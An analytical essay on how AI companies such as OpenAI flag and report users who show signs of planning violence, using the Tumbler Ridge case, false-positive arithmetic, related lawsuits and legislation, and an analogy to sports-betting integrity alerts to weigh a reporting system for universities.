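An AI company may see a threat long before any institution does. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who, on 10 February 2026, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, five of them students at the secondary school there. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had examined the account and the company had closed it. OpenAI did not tell the police because the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The killer then opened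 a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police named her.

OpenAI's staff may have disagreed about whether to contact the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, cites reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police. It adds that OpenAI explained its caution by saying that frequent referrals could distress young people when officers turned up unannounced.

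OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process:

1. Software scans chats for signs of violence.
2. Trained staff read what it flags, with the surrounding conversation, and close accounts that break the rules.
3. Investigators assess the more serious cases against structured criteria, with advice from mental health experts in difficult ones.
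4. The company tells the police if there is an imminent and credible risk to others, even when the user has not named a target, a weapon or a time.

O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account it closed in June 2025.

The threshold for reporting users is hard to set, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 of a company's 800 million users are planning an attack. Software that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the rest will flag about 8,000 innocent people. If staff clear 99% of those and recognise 80% of the 90 attackers, the company reports 72 attackers and 80 innocent people, and misses 28 attackers. With a looser threshold, it might report 85 attackers, but perhaps 800 innocent people too.

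OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026 but did not say how many led to an arrest or turned out to be mistakes (Rijo, 2026). *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* describes one Brazilian case in which OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. Police held a farmer for 54 days on suspicion of planning to kill his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The objection is fair because a reply can change the meaning of the next message. A disciplinary panel should also insist on seeing both sides of a chat.

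British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports their allegation that the company's leaders rejected its reviewers' recommendation to tell the police. No court has tested the allegation. The lawsuit draws on *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has applied this duty to an AI company. A therapist knows the patient, while OpenAI's reviewers had only an account and its messages, though the plaintiffs say those messages alarmed them.

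OpenAI refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported on 5 December that a California judge had ordered the company to make them public. Canada's Parliament is considering Bill C-34, introduced in June. paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that the bill would require chatbot companies to have protocols for crises that involve violence.

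OpenAI's published process mentions police, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, and a "trusted contact" whom an adult user may choose, but not employers or universities. Since July 2026, OpenAI has told linked parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence, Bot Mutiny reports. Its privacy policy more broadly lets it share data with "industry peers, or other third parties" where the law allows, according to ConductAtlas' *Government Authority Data Disclosure*. But if the Stored Communications Act covers chats, its emergency exception allows the company to disclose them to a government body, not to a private college.

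### Jontay Porter and an alert system for AI

Betting firms warn the employers of people they suspect. On 20 March 2024 Jontay Porter, a reserve for the Toronto Raptors basketball team, left a game after about three minutes, saying he felt ill. Someone had bet $80,000 that he would do badly, to win $1.1 million. The bet was frozen because it was unusually large for a reserve player, and betting firms and a company that monitors betting markets alerted the National Basketball Association (NBA).

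The league found that Porter had told a gambler about his health before the game and had bet on NBA games. It banned him for life on 17 April, 28 days after the game. The FBI and federal prosecutors in Brooklyn also pursued the gamblers, whom the league could not punish. Porter pleaded guilty in July 2024 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

Leagues cannot always establish what happened after an alert. Betting firms reported unusual bets on Terry Rozier, then of the Charlotte Hornets, in a March 2023 game. The NBA investigated and found no breach of its rules. In October 2025 federal prosecutors, who can subpoena records and search phones, charged him with helping gamblers. He pleaded not guilty.

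A similar system for AI would need five things that the betting industry already has:

- **A recognisable signal.** A betting firm knows what people normally stake on a reserve. An AI company might notice an account that has made sexual images of 20 real people, but it can't tell that an essay breaks the rules, because the same request may be banned in one Durham module and compulsory in another.
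- **A known customer.** Licensed American betting firms must check who their customers are. Many chatbot accounts have little more than an email address behind them, though one from a university would help.
- **Someone to tell.** A bet on Porter concerns the NBA. A chat seldom shows which university or employer the user belongs to.
- **Permission to share.** Betting firms work under licences and agreements that provide for such reports. An AI company would need a change in the law or the user's consent, which a university could request when it supplies the account.
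- **A body that can investigate further.** The FBI could examine the gamblers' phones, whereas a university that received an alert would still need the police for that.

Part of the system already exists for images of child abuse. OpenAI reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that reviews the reports and sends them to the police. The company made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, though one user can account for several. A clearing house for sexual deepfakes of adults could work similarly. It would notify a university only when the police agreed that the suspect was one of its students and that the warning would not harm their investigation.

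Mistakes would do more harm than they do in betting. A firm that wrongly freezes a bet can pay the winnings late, but a university can't restore the term a student loses to a suspension based on a mistaken alert. The university would need to show the student the alert, including both sides of any chat it rests on, before deciding anything.
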